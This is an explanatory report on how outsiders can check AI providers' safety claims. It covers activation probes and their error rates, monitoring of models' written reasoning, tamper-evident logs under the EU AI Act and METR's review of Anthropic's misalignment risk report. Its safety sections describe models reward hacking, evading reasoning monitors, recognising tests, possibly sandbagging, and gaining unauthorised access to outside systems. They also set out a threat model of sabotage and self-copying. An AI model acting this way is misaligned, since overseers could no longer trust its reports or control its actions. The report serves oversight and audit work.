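The 5% false-alarm rate in the threshold's description held only for data like the validation set. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding work, 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, a company that stages attacks on AI systems. The last figure is very uncertain because the sample was small, but a provider that reports one false-alarm rate for all its traffic clearly omits how much the rate varies between kinds of traffic.

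### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful requests (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Among a million requests, the probe flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 1,090 alarms are correct. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, about 90% of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

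The false-alarm rate in this example is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, evaluates a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 at a threshold that refuses 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The preferred probe for Gemini catches 91.4% of short attacks and raises false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests, so at the same base rate only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

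The score itself can mislead for the same reason. Nearly half of the conversations used to train the Beam probe contained something harmful. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm when half the data are harmful, the same score means a chance of about 0.09% when only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another classifier had the same error rates as the probe in the example, and its errors were independent of the probe's. If the system acted only when both flagged a request, it would act on 81 harmful requests and about one harmless one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. That is a good reason to pair them, although real errors are never as independent as in this calculation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*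 (2026) describes a stack of checks on the company's internal traffic, with probes at the bottom, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and people.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If each step of a harmless task independently has a probability p of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, about 39% of harmless 500-step tasks would set off an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore argues that providers should count errors in the unit that an alarm interrupts, such as a task.

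Gao also shows that a probe can detect poorly despite a high AUROC, the usual quality score. AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. In one experiment, a probe had to predict whether an agent that had just read text containing an attacker's instructions would carry them out. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in ten attempts. This result is only suggestive, because Gao had required 40 such cases for a firm conclusion. The two measures can differ because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases that score highest. The looser thresholds also did badly. When the intended false-alarm rate was 10%, the actual rate was between 18.7% and 20%.

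### Written reasoning as a second signal

The text that a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, is easier for people to read than a list of activations. A monitor, usually another language model, can search it for signs of cheating or sabotage. The text can omit factors that influenced the answer, but *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that monitoring can still work as long as dangerous tasks require reasoning that the monitor can read. Monitoring fails if the model reasons without writing, or writes in a code that the monitor cannot decode.

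Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's written reasoning can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), as Gao summarises it, offers a metric and a broad set of tests, which fall into three types. An intervention test changes something, such as adding a hint to the prompt, and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect. A process test concerns how the model reached its answer, and an outcome-property test concerns a feature of the result, such as a flaw planted in a program.

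Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have another language model grade the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. But the method measures how models reason by default, and the researchers say it cannot replace tests on models that try to evade a monitor.

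Evidence is mixed on whether models can evade monitoring of their written reasoning. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of research summaries, reports a 2026 finding that models followed instructions about how to reason at a median rate of 2.7%, compared with 49% for instructions about the final output. More reinforcement learning lowered the rate for reasoning. A model that cannot control its reasoning on request will probably struggle to disguise it. But this may already be changing. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that newer models can control their reasoning better. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking.

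Providers can also train for monitorability, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out an objective for doing so. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and anyone who relies on written reasoning has to measure monitorability again after each round of training.

A model's activations may reveal some of what its written reasoning omits. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut its developers did not want, such as copying a solution from memory. Three leading open models did this in 50% to 96% of their attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Goodfire reports that its probes detected cases that monitors of the written reasoning missed.

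Anthropic researchers have also tried to translate activations into prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), they trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Because the training rewards good reconstruction rather than truthful description, the researchers checked these cases by other methods.

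### What an outsider could verify

Suppose a provider tells a regulator that it screens every request with a probe called "cyber misuse". It won't want to publish w and b, because attackers could use them to design requests that score low. It can instead publish commitments to the model's weights and to the probe, including the layer, the rule for combining tokens and the threshold. For a given request, a cryptographic proof that the computation ran, or an attestation from a TEE, could then show that the committed probe produced the score from the committed model's activations. Most of the computation goes into proving where the activations came from, because a linear probe on Beam needs only 5,120 multiplications per token, while the model needs billions. Activation fingerprints, which identify a model from its internal numbers, might check that part with less computation.

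None of this shows that the probe detects cyber misuse. The provider could fill w with random numbers, commit to them and still prove that it computed every score correctly. More plausibly, an honest provider's probe might respond partly to the topic of computer security. The preferred probe in the Gemini results did this to some extent, flagging 6.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.7% of ordinary requests.

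The regulator would have to test the probe on fresh data. It would first need to define the claim, and Gao lists eight things to specify, including what the probe predicts, when it reads the activations, what counts as one case and how the provider set the threshold. The regulator would then collect examples the provider had never seen, including harmless security questions, long documents and disguised attacks, and have independent experts label them. The provider could run these examples through the committed system and return the scores with proofs, so the regulator would not need to see the probe or the model's weights.

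Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many examples. Under the formula Gao uses, certifying a rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, all passing without an alarm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 suitable cases, too few to certify even a 10% rate. Recall is harder to test because real attacks are rare and experts have to write or find examples. If the probe caught 90 of 100 attacks, its true recall could still plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

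The labels need checking as well. Alfano and colleagues took theirs from a language model that answered a fixed set of questions about their policy. When they looked at chunks that the probe had flagged but the language model had labelled harmless, many seemed harmful. The reported false-alarm rate may therefore be too high, and a regulator that used the same labelling model would repeat its mistakes.

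Goodfire derived its signal for reward hacking from simple examples of computer code, then searched internet text for the passages that raised the signal most. One was about computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests, so the signal evidently extends beyond code to the general idea of gaming a measure. This makes an accidental correlation with reward hacking less likely, but it doesn't give an error rate, and a model might produce the same signal when it merely discusses cheating.

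Any such validation applies to one version of the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether a frozen probe stays valid after routine changes such as fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision. These changes can alter what a given pattern of activations means. The regulator would know from a new commitment to the weights that the model had changed, and would have reason to repeat the tests.

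The regulator also needs to know that the probe covers all the traffic it should. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside an AI developer to test its claims about monitoring, including whether monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators can do this work only if the developer lets them in. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to govern models in use, one of which is monitoring their written reasoning. It finds that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial production, though this assessment assumes that the provider cooperates.

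### How far to rely on internal signals

The best argument for probes is that they take so little computation that they can run on every conversation. They can also flag a harmful answer before the model finishes it, and engineers can get a score without reading private conversations. Running probes on every conversation is more likely to detect rare but serious misuse than checking transcripts occasionally.

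Gao cautions against treating activations as a view of what a model is hiding, as some advocates do. A fixed model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information that is absent from the complete input and earlier output. An analyst with that full record and unlimited computing power could predict misconduct at least as well without the activations. Real monitors have limited computing power, and a probe can find in one step what a text classifier would need much more data or computation to find. This advantage has to be shown case by case. When Alfano and colleagues tested isolated requests instead of long sessions, all three language models they tried outperformed the probe at low false-alarm rates.

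Determined attackers are a more serious problem. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam and found that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not have learned to avoid it. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals in the test, the probe missed at least one successful attack. An investigated alarm is therefore much stronger evidence of misuse than a low score is of its absence.

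The provider can also weaken the signal by training on it. If it penalises a model whenever a probe raises an alarm, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving with activations that the probe scores as harmless. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would withstand this training. Citing earlier research, they note that written reasoning has the same weakness. A proof that the probe ran correctly on a request would not reveal such training, so a verifier would also need evidence of how the provider had used the probe's scores in training.

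## Event logs under the EU AI Act and how to make them tamper-evident

Anthropic chose which records of the Claude faults to keep and publish, and providers that run probes can choose whether to log the scores. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, will remove some of this choice for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment or face recognition. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. A coding assistant is in neither group, so the Act's logging rules would not have covered Claude Code.

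In the Act, a provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system, so a bank that builds and uses its own loan classifier is both provider and deployer.

### What a high-risk system must record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people recognise when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, track its performance after release, and monitor its use. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields to record. A bank would have to work out for itself that it needs to log the data supplier's name as well as the score to trace a fault like the monthly incomes.

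Only remote biometric identification gets a specific list. These systems identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database, as when police search camera footage for a suspect's face. A system that merely confirms that you are who you claim to be, such as a passport gate, doesn't count. The log must contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
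- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result (as a rule, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it)

If a system at a railway station compares 50,000 faces with a list of wanted people and reports 12 matches, the minimum log would contain 12 images. An auditor could check how many of those matches were mistakes, but not how many wanted people the system missed, because the Act does not require the other 49,988 images to be logged. That omission is reasonable, since it avoids storing the faces of everyone who took a train. The reason for omitting the similarity score, the threshold and the model version is less clear, because none of them would expose a passer-by. If the operator lowered the threshold and the number of matches doubled, an auditor could not determine the cause from the minimum fields.

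*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises ordinary event logs for a different omission. It argues that when people and AI systems work together, logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. For example, a bank's log might record that a loan officer confirmed a refusal, but not that the officer confirmed 200 refusals in ten minutes without opening a file. The practical point is good, but the legal claim is more debatable, because Article 12 leaves the choice of events so open that a bank could defend logging much less.

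### Retention and access

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Banks keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Six months is short for lending, where a borrower may default after three years. If a bank deleted its records after six months, neither it nor a regulator could connect the default to the inputs behind the loan decision. For a loan classifier, a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" is probably much longer than six months, but the Act gives no figure.

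Under Article 21, an authority that wants to see the logs must send the provider a reasoned request. Article 74 determines which authority is responsible. For a bank's loan classifier, it is normally the national financial supervisor. For face recognition by the police, it is a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. These authorities also get full access to the documentation and the training and testing data, as far as their tasks require. They can see source code only if other checks have failed or proved insufficient and they need the code to assess whether the system complies.

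*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives some of this work to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Office is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a recruitment tool that a large AI laboratory builds on its own model. Financial supervisors generally remain responsible for banks' systems. The Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, and order it to retain any data needed to assess compliance. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

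Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documentation through the responsible authority when their work requires it. All these authorities must respect confidentiality. A refused applicant can complain to an authority and ask the bank for an explanation, but the logging articles do not give the applicant a right to see the log.

### Application dates and the unfinished standard

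None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For safety components of products covered by Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The wording of the duties is unchanged. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities.

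Many older systems will be exempt for longer, perhaps permanently. If a bank puts its classifier into service before 2 December 2027, the logging rules will apply only if the bank later changes the classifier's design significantly. It is not obvious whether retraining the same model on newer loans would count. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model if the design stays the same. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

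The logging standard is among those running late. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), describes common capabilities and requirements for recording events, and an information model that sets out what the records contain and how they relate. National standards bodies finished voting on the draft on 11 February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final-draft stage but was not finished.

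CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard, builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. It went out to national members for comment in May 2026, and its first part, prEN 18229-1, covers logging. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what to log for monitoring after release, and what deployers need to see, with special provisions for remote biometric identification. It distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings.

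The European standard matters most for compliance because it could give companies a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The presumption applies only once the published standard is also listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission lists a standard only after checking that it accurately reflects the Act.

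In October 2025, the European standards bodies took exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). But the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European adoption of the international standard, forecast publication on 14 June 2027, which would leave less than six months before the first duties apply.

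### A record in the OpenTelemetry format

Engineers who need a log format today can use OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, although these have no special status under the Act. If the bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips, each call produces a span with a start time, an end time and named fields. The values below are invented.

| Field | Value | Status in the conventions |
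|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | example-ai | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | payslip-reader | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | payslip-reader-v7 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | stop | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 1,840 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 36 | Recommended |
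| `gen_ai.input.messages` | (absent) | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | (absent) | Opt-in |

A program could use these records to check that every call went to an approved model version, but not whether the model read a payslip correctly, because the records include neither the payslip nor the model's answer. The bank would also have to add fields for the application number, the decision and the officer who reviewed it.

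Under the conventions, operators who need the prompts and answers can switch on the two message fields, which puts the full text into the span, where anyone with access to the telemetry can read it. They can also keep the text in a separate store with stricter access and put only a reference to it in the span. The separate store is the better choice for a bank, since an engineer investigating slow responses doesn't need to read payslips.

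Two software engineering practices could make such records unreliable as evidence. Teams often save traces for only a sample of requests, perhaps one in ten, to reduce storage. That is enough to measure response times, but nine out of ten refusals would go unrecorded. Field names also change. In 2025 the project replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a program that searches for the old name would find nothing in newer records. A verifier therefore needs to know the sampling rate and the version of the conventions.

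Nothing in the format stops the bank from editing a record later. To make edits detectable, the bank needs to add hashes.

### From a hash chain to outside witnesses

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. For each new entry, the software hashes the entry to get eᵢ, then combines it with the previous value in the chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H stands for the hash function. Suppose an employee changes entry 500 from "declined" to "withdrawn by applicant". This changes e₅₀₀, and therefore h₅₀₀ and every later value in the chain. But the employee may be able to recompute all these values in seconds, and the altered chain would then look consistent. The chain helps only if someone outside the bank holds a copy of a recent value. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records in the classified pages of *The New York Times*. If someone later altered those records,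 their hash would no longer match the one in the printed copies.

Checking an entry in a chain also takes a lot of data. Suppose a log has 1,048,576 entries and a regulator holds the latest value. To confirm that the first entry belongs to the chain, the regulator needs the hashes of all 1,048,575 later entries, which total about 33.6 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

A Merkle tree cuts this to 640 bytes by hashing entries in pairs. For a log of four decisions with hashes a, b, c and d, the software computes p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d), then the root r = H(p, q). The bank publishes r.

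An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree. To prove that the third decision is there, the bank gives the regulator the decision, its position, and the two hashes d and p. The regulator hashes the decision to get c, computes H(c, d) to get q, then computes H(p, q) and compares the result with the published root. If the bank had altered the decision, the result would differ, because it is computationally infeasible to find another decision that gives the same root. The regulator does not need to see the other three decisions.

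A proof for one entry in a log of four needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a log twice as long, it needs 672 bytes.

The root changes whenever the bank adds a decision, so the regulator needs a consistency proof to check that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. When the log had three entries, its root was H(p, c). After the fourth, it is H(p, H(c, d)). The bank supplies p, c and d, and the regulator recomputes both roots. If the bank had changed the second decision in the meantime, p would have changed, so no single value of p would give both roots. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes, however old the earlier root is.

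A dishonest bank could still keep two logs, one with 400 embarrassing refusals and one without, and show the full log to refused applicants and the other to the regulator. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions, so the regulator and the applicants would discover the fraud only if they compared roots.

Outside witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it signed. When the bank publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is correct. Verifiers accept only roots with enough signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and a root needs four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. The witnesses see hashes and proofs but no loan decisions.

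A public log with these proofs is called a transparency log. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose wrongly issued website certificates, and Google uses one to publish the code that runs on the servers behind its Recorder app. An ordinary processor can build a tree for a million entries in only a second or two, and a regulator that collected a root every hour would store 768 bytes a day. Finding independent organisations willing to run the witnesses reliably is probably harder than the computing.

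### Testing the log against the four questions

A witnessed tree gives a regulator strong evidence of whether a record has been altered, but only from the moment the bank publishes a root that covers it. If the bank publishes hourly, an employee has up to an hour to change an entry without leaving a trace. Publishing roots more often shortens this window.

The tree only partly ensures that the log is complete. If the bank removed an entry already in the tree, the next consistency proof would fail, but a refusal that the bank never logged would still leave no trace.

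Signed receipts can help reveal decisions missing from the log. Suppose the bank has to give every applicant a signed receipt for the decision, and anyone can check whether the log contains the matching entry. If the bank leaves out 400 refusals and each of those applicants independently has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. This works because refused applicants know that a decision took place. But an AI agent working inside a company may take thousands of steps that nobody outside knows about, so no outsider would have receipts to check.

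Hashing gives no evidence that the bank computed a result as claimed. If the bank ran a cheaper model and logged "payslip-reader-v7", the tree would preserve the false entry just as it would a true one. Hashing also does not show that a field's label is accurate, so every inclusion proof would succeed during the income fault. The same limits apply to anything built on the log. Even a proof that every logged action obeyed a rule would not cover unlogged actions.

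Even so, committing to a record early makes lying harder. If Anthropic had published hourly roots in August 2025, an auditor with access could have confirmed that the routing records behind the 16% figure dated from August and that nobody had edited them since. To mislead the auditor, a company would have had to falsify its records as the fault happened, before it knew which ones would matter.

### Whether the Act requires tamper-evidence

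The Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't mention hashes or any other protection against later changes. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That requirement is aimed at intruders, whereas the regulator is worried about an authorised employee of the bank. A finished standard might recommend hashing, but following a harmonised standard is voluntary. The bank could comply with Article 12 while keeping its log in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit.

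The Act relies on punishment and inspection instead. A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the 2026 amendments, AI Office inspectors can also seal records during an inspection. These powers are useful, but a fine deters only if somebody can show that the log is false, and a seal protects a record only from the day the inspectors arrive. Published roots would protect it within an hour of the decision. Their absence is a weakness in the Act, given how little they cost.

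A log from which nothing can disappear may conflict with privacy law, which often requires deletion. Under Article 26, for example, police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect must generally obtain authorisation within 48 hours. If the judge or other authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. They could not do so if the image itself were in a log that nobody can change.

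The usual solution is to keep the image outside the tree and log only a commitment to it. To delete the image, the police erase it and the commitment's secret random number. The remaining hash reveals nothing usable about the face, and the proofs for all other entries still work. An auditor can see that an entry existed and that its content is gone, and a separate entry can record why it was deleted. Lawyers may still argue about whether the hash counts as personal data.

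### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A log can keep hashes after the content is deleted, but some questions can be answered only from the content. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. To show that ChatGPT reproduced them, the newspaper needed the text of actual answers, not just the model names and token counts that an OpenTelemetry span contains by default.

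OpenAI normally removed chats from its systems within 30 days after a user deleted them. The newspaper and other news publishers argued that these chats might contain evidence, since people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it.

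The order covered ChatGPT's free version, its Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most API customers. It did not cover Enterprise, Edu, or API customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their content. The users who kept their privacy were therefore mainly those whose content OpenAI had never stored or who had an institution to negotiate for them. OpenAI said it kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Wang denied a ChatGPT user's request to join the case and argue that the order exposed private conversations. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection to the order.

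The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion schedule for most users. It still had to keep the data it had already saved, including chats that users had deleted during the more than four months the duty was in force, and to go on preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

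The publishers also wanted to read conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. The court found that users' privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could read the sample.

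Removing names and addresses from whole conversations gives limited protection, because someone who mentions a rare illness, a job and a small town can still be recognisable. But OpenAI's proposal would have left the publishers dependent on OpenAI to search for evidence against itself. The AI Office's new power to order companies to retain data could raise the same conflict outside copyright law. A provider can keep a promise to delete conversations only until a court or regulator orders otherwise, so users are best protected when the provider never stores the text.

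## METR's review of Anthropic's evidence on its own models

Hashes and witnesses can show that nobody has altered a record, but not what the record means. No program can judge that for a claim such as "our models are unlikely to sabotage our work", so some AI companies have let outside experts examine their evidence. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, published one such review on 20 October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

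### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers the situation on 15 July 2026. METR reviewed the section on two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that Anthropic used only internally and calls Model 2. The section assesses the risk that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including planting backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself to outside computers. It rates the overall risk as low, up from very low in the previous report in February, though it thinks the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

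The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, the risk is roughly the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and how likely it is to get past the safeguards.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if unchecked | Chance of getting past safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
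| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and limited to certain contexts | Low, when combined with harm | (combined with likelihood) | Low |

Many of these ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic has not observed severe hidden misalignment, but that is good evidence of its absence only if Anthropic's methods would have found it. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment. If monitoring would expose such a model 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%. If monitoring would expose such a model only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%.

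Most of the report's evidence on monitoring is in an appendix on internal use. The appendix includes evaluations of automated monitors, which read transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) after the event. Other safeguards can stop an action before it does damage. They include sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach), classifiers that block some actions, and reviews of proposed code changes.

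Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts at sabotage, that many would happen where monitors operate, and that the company would detect at least one in time to respond. If each of ten attempts independently had a 20% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But a model that knew where the monitors were could make all ten attempts elsewhere. Catching one of many attempts also doesn't help against a single irreversible act, such as a model copying itself outside the company. Anthropic argues separately that its safeguards would probably stop such acts.

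The report acknowledges several weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also published it before reviewing the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What METR concluded

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains passages that Anthropic removed from the public one. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments on the draft, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but did not change any conclusions.

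Jurkovic and colleagues reached four main conclusions:

- Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.
- They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
- They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
- Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

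Accepting the rating is consistent with rejecting much of the argument for it. A model that cannot carry out a long, complicated sabotage without blundering is fairly safe even if monitoring is poor. But this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. The review concerned models from July, and METR's *Updates* (2026) show that the organisation had evaluated a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, by 22 September. Evidence of limited capabilities is also not entirely separate from the other evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately do badly on the tests that measure them.

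Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a full public description of gaps in its monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The risk of exploitation justifies withholding details, but not leaving readers with too favourable a picture. METR told the public that the monitoring was weaker than it looked without describing a single example, and Anthropic could have done the same.

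An earlier METR review had a similar outcome. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, helped persuade it.

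### Who selects the evidence

For the October review, METR used only one document, which Anthropic wrote. A reviewer in that position can find a weak inference or a contradiction, but is unlikely to notice a missing transcript.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how transcripts can go missing by accident. In July, the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had drawn any conclusions, and found a fourth incident in that set.

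Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. An auditor could not easily check that result with a random sample. Even if 100 transcripts contained evidence of such incidents, a sample of 3,000 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any. The auditor would have to test the search itself, for instance by planting realistic incidents in the data and counting how many the search finds.

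Outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI also depended on the company for data. Hundreds of AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research covered 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They made some of their major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The AI agents they used to help with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident.

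A transparency log of transcripts would reduce this dependence because the auditor could choose which ones to read, but it would still omit any activity the company never recorded.

### What the reviewer may publish

The October review was among the last under the old terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings. It can still require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic had shown METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment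 on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

Giving an auditor more access can leave the public with less to check, because the auditor sees more that it cannot publish and readers have to rely more on its judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) addressed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing in the October review, which rested on much less evidence.

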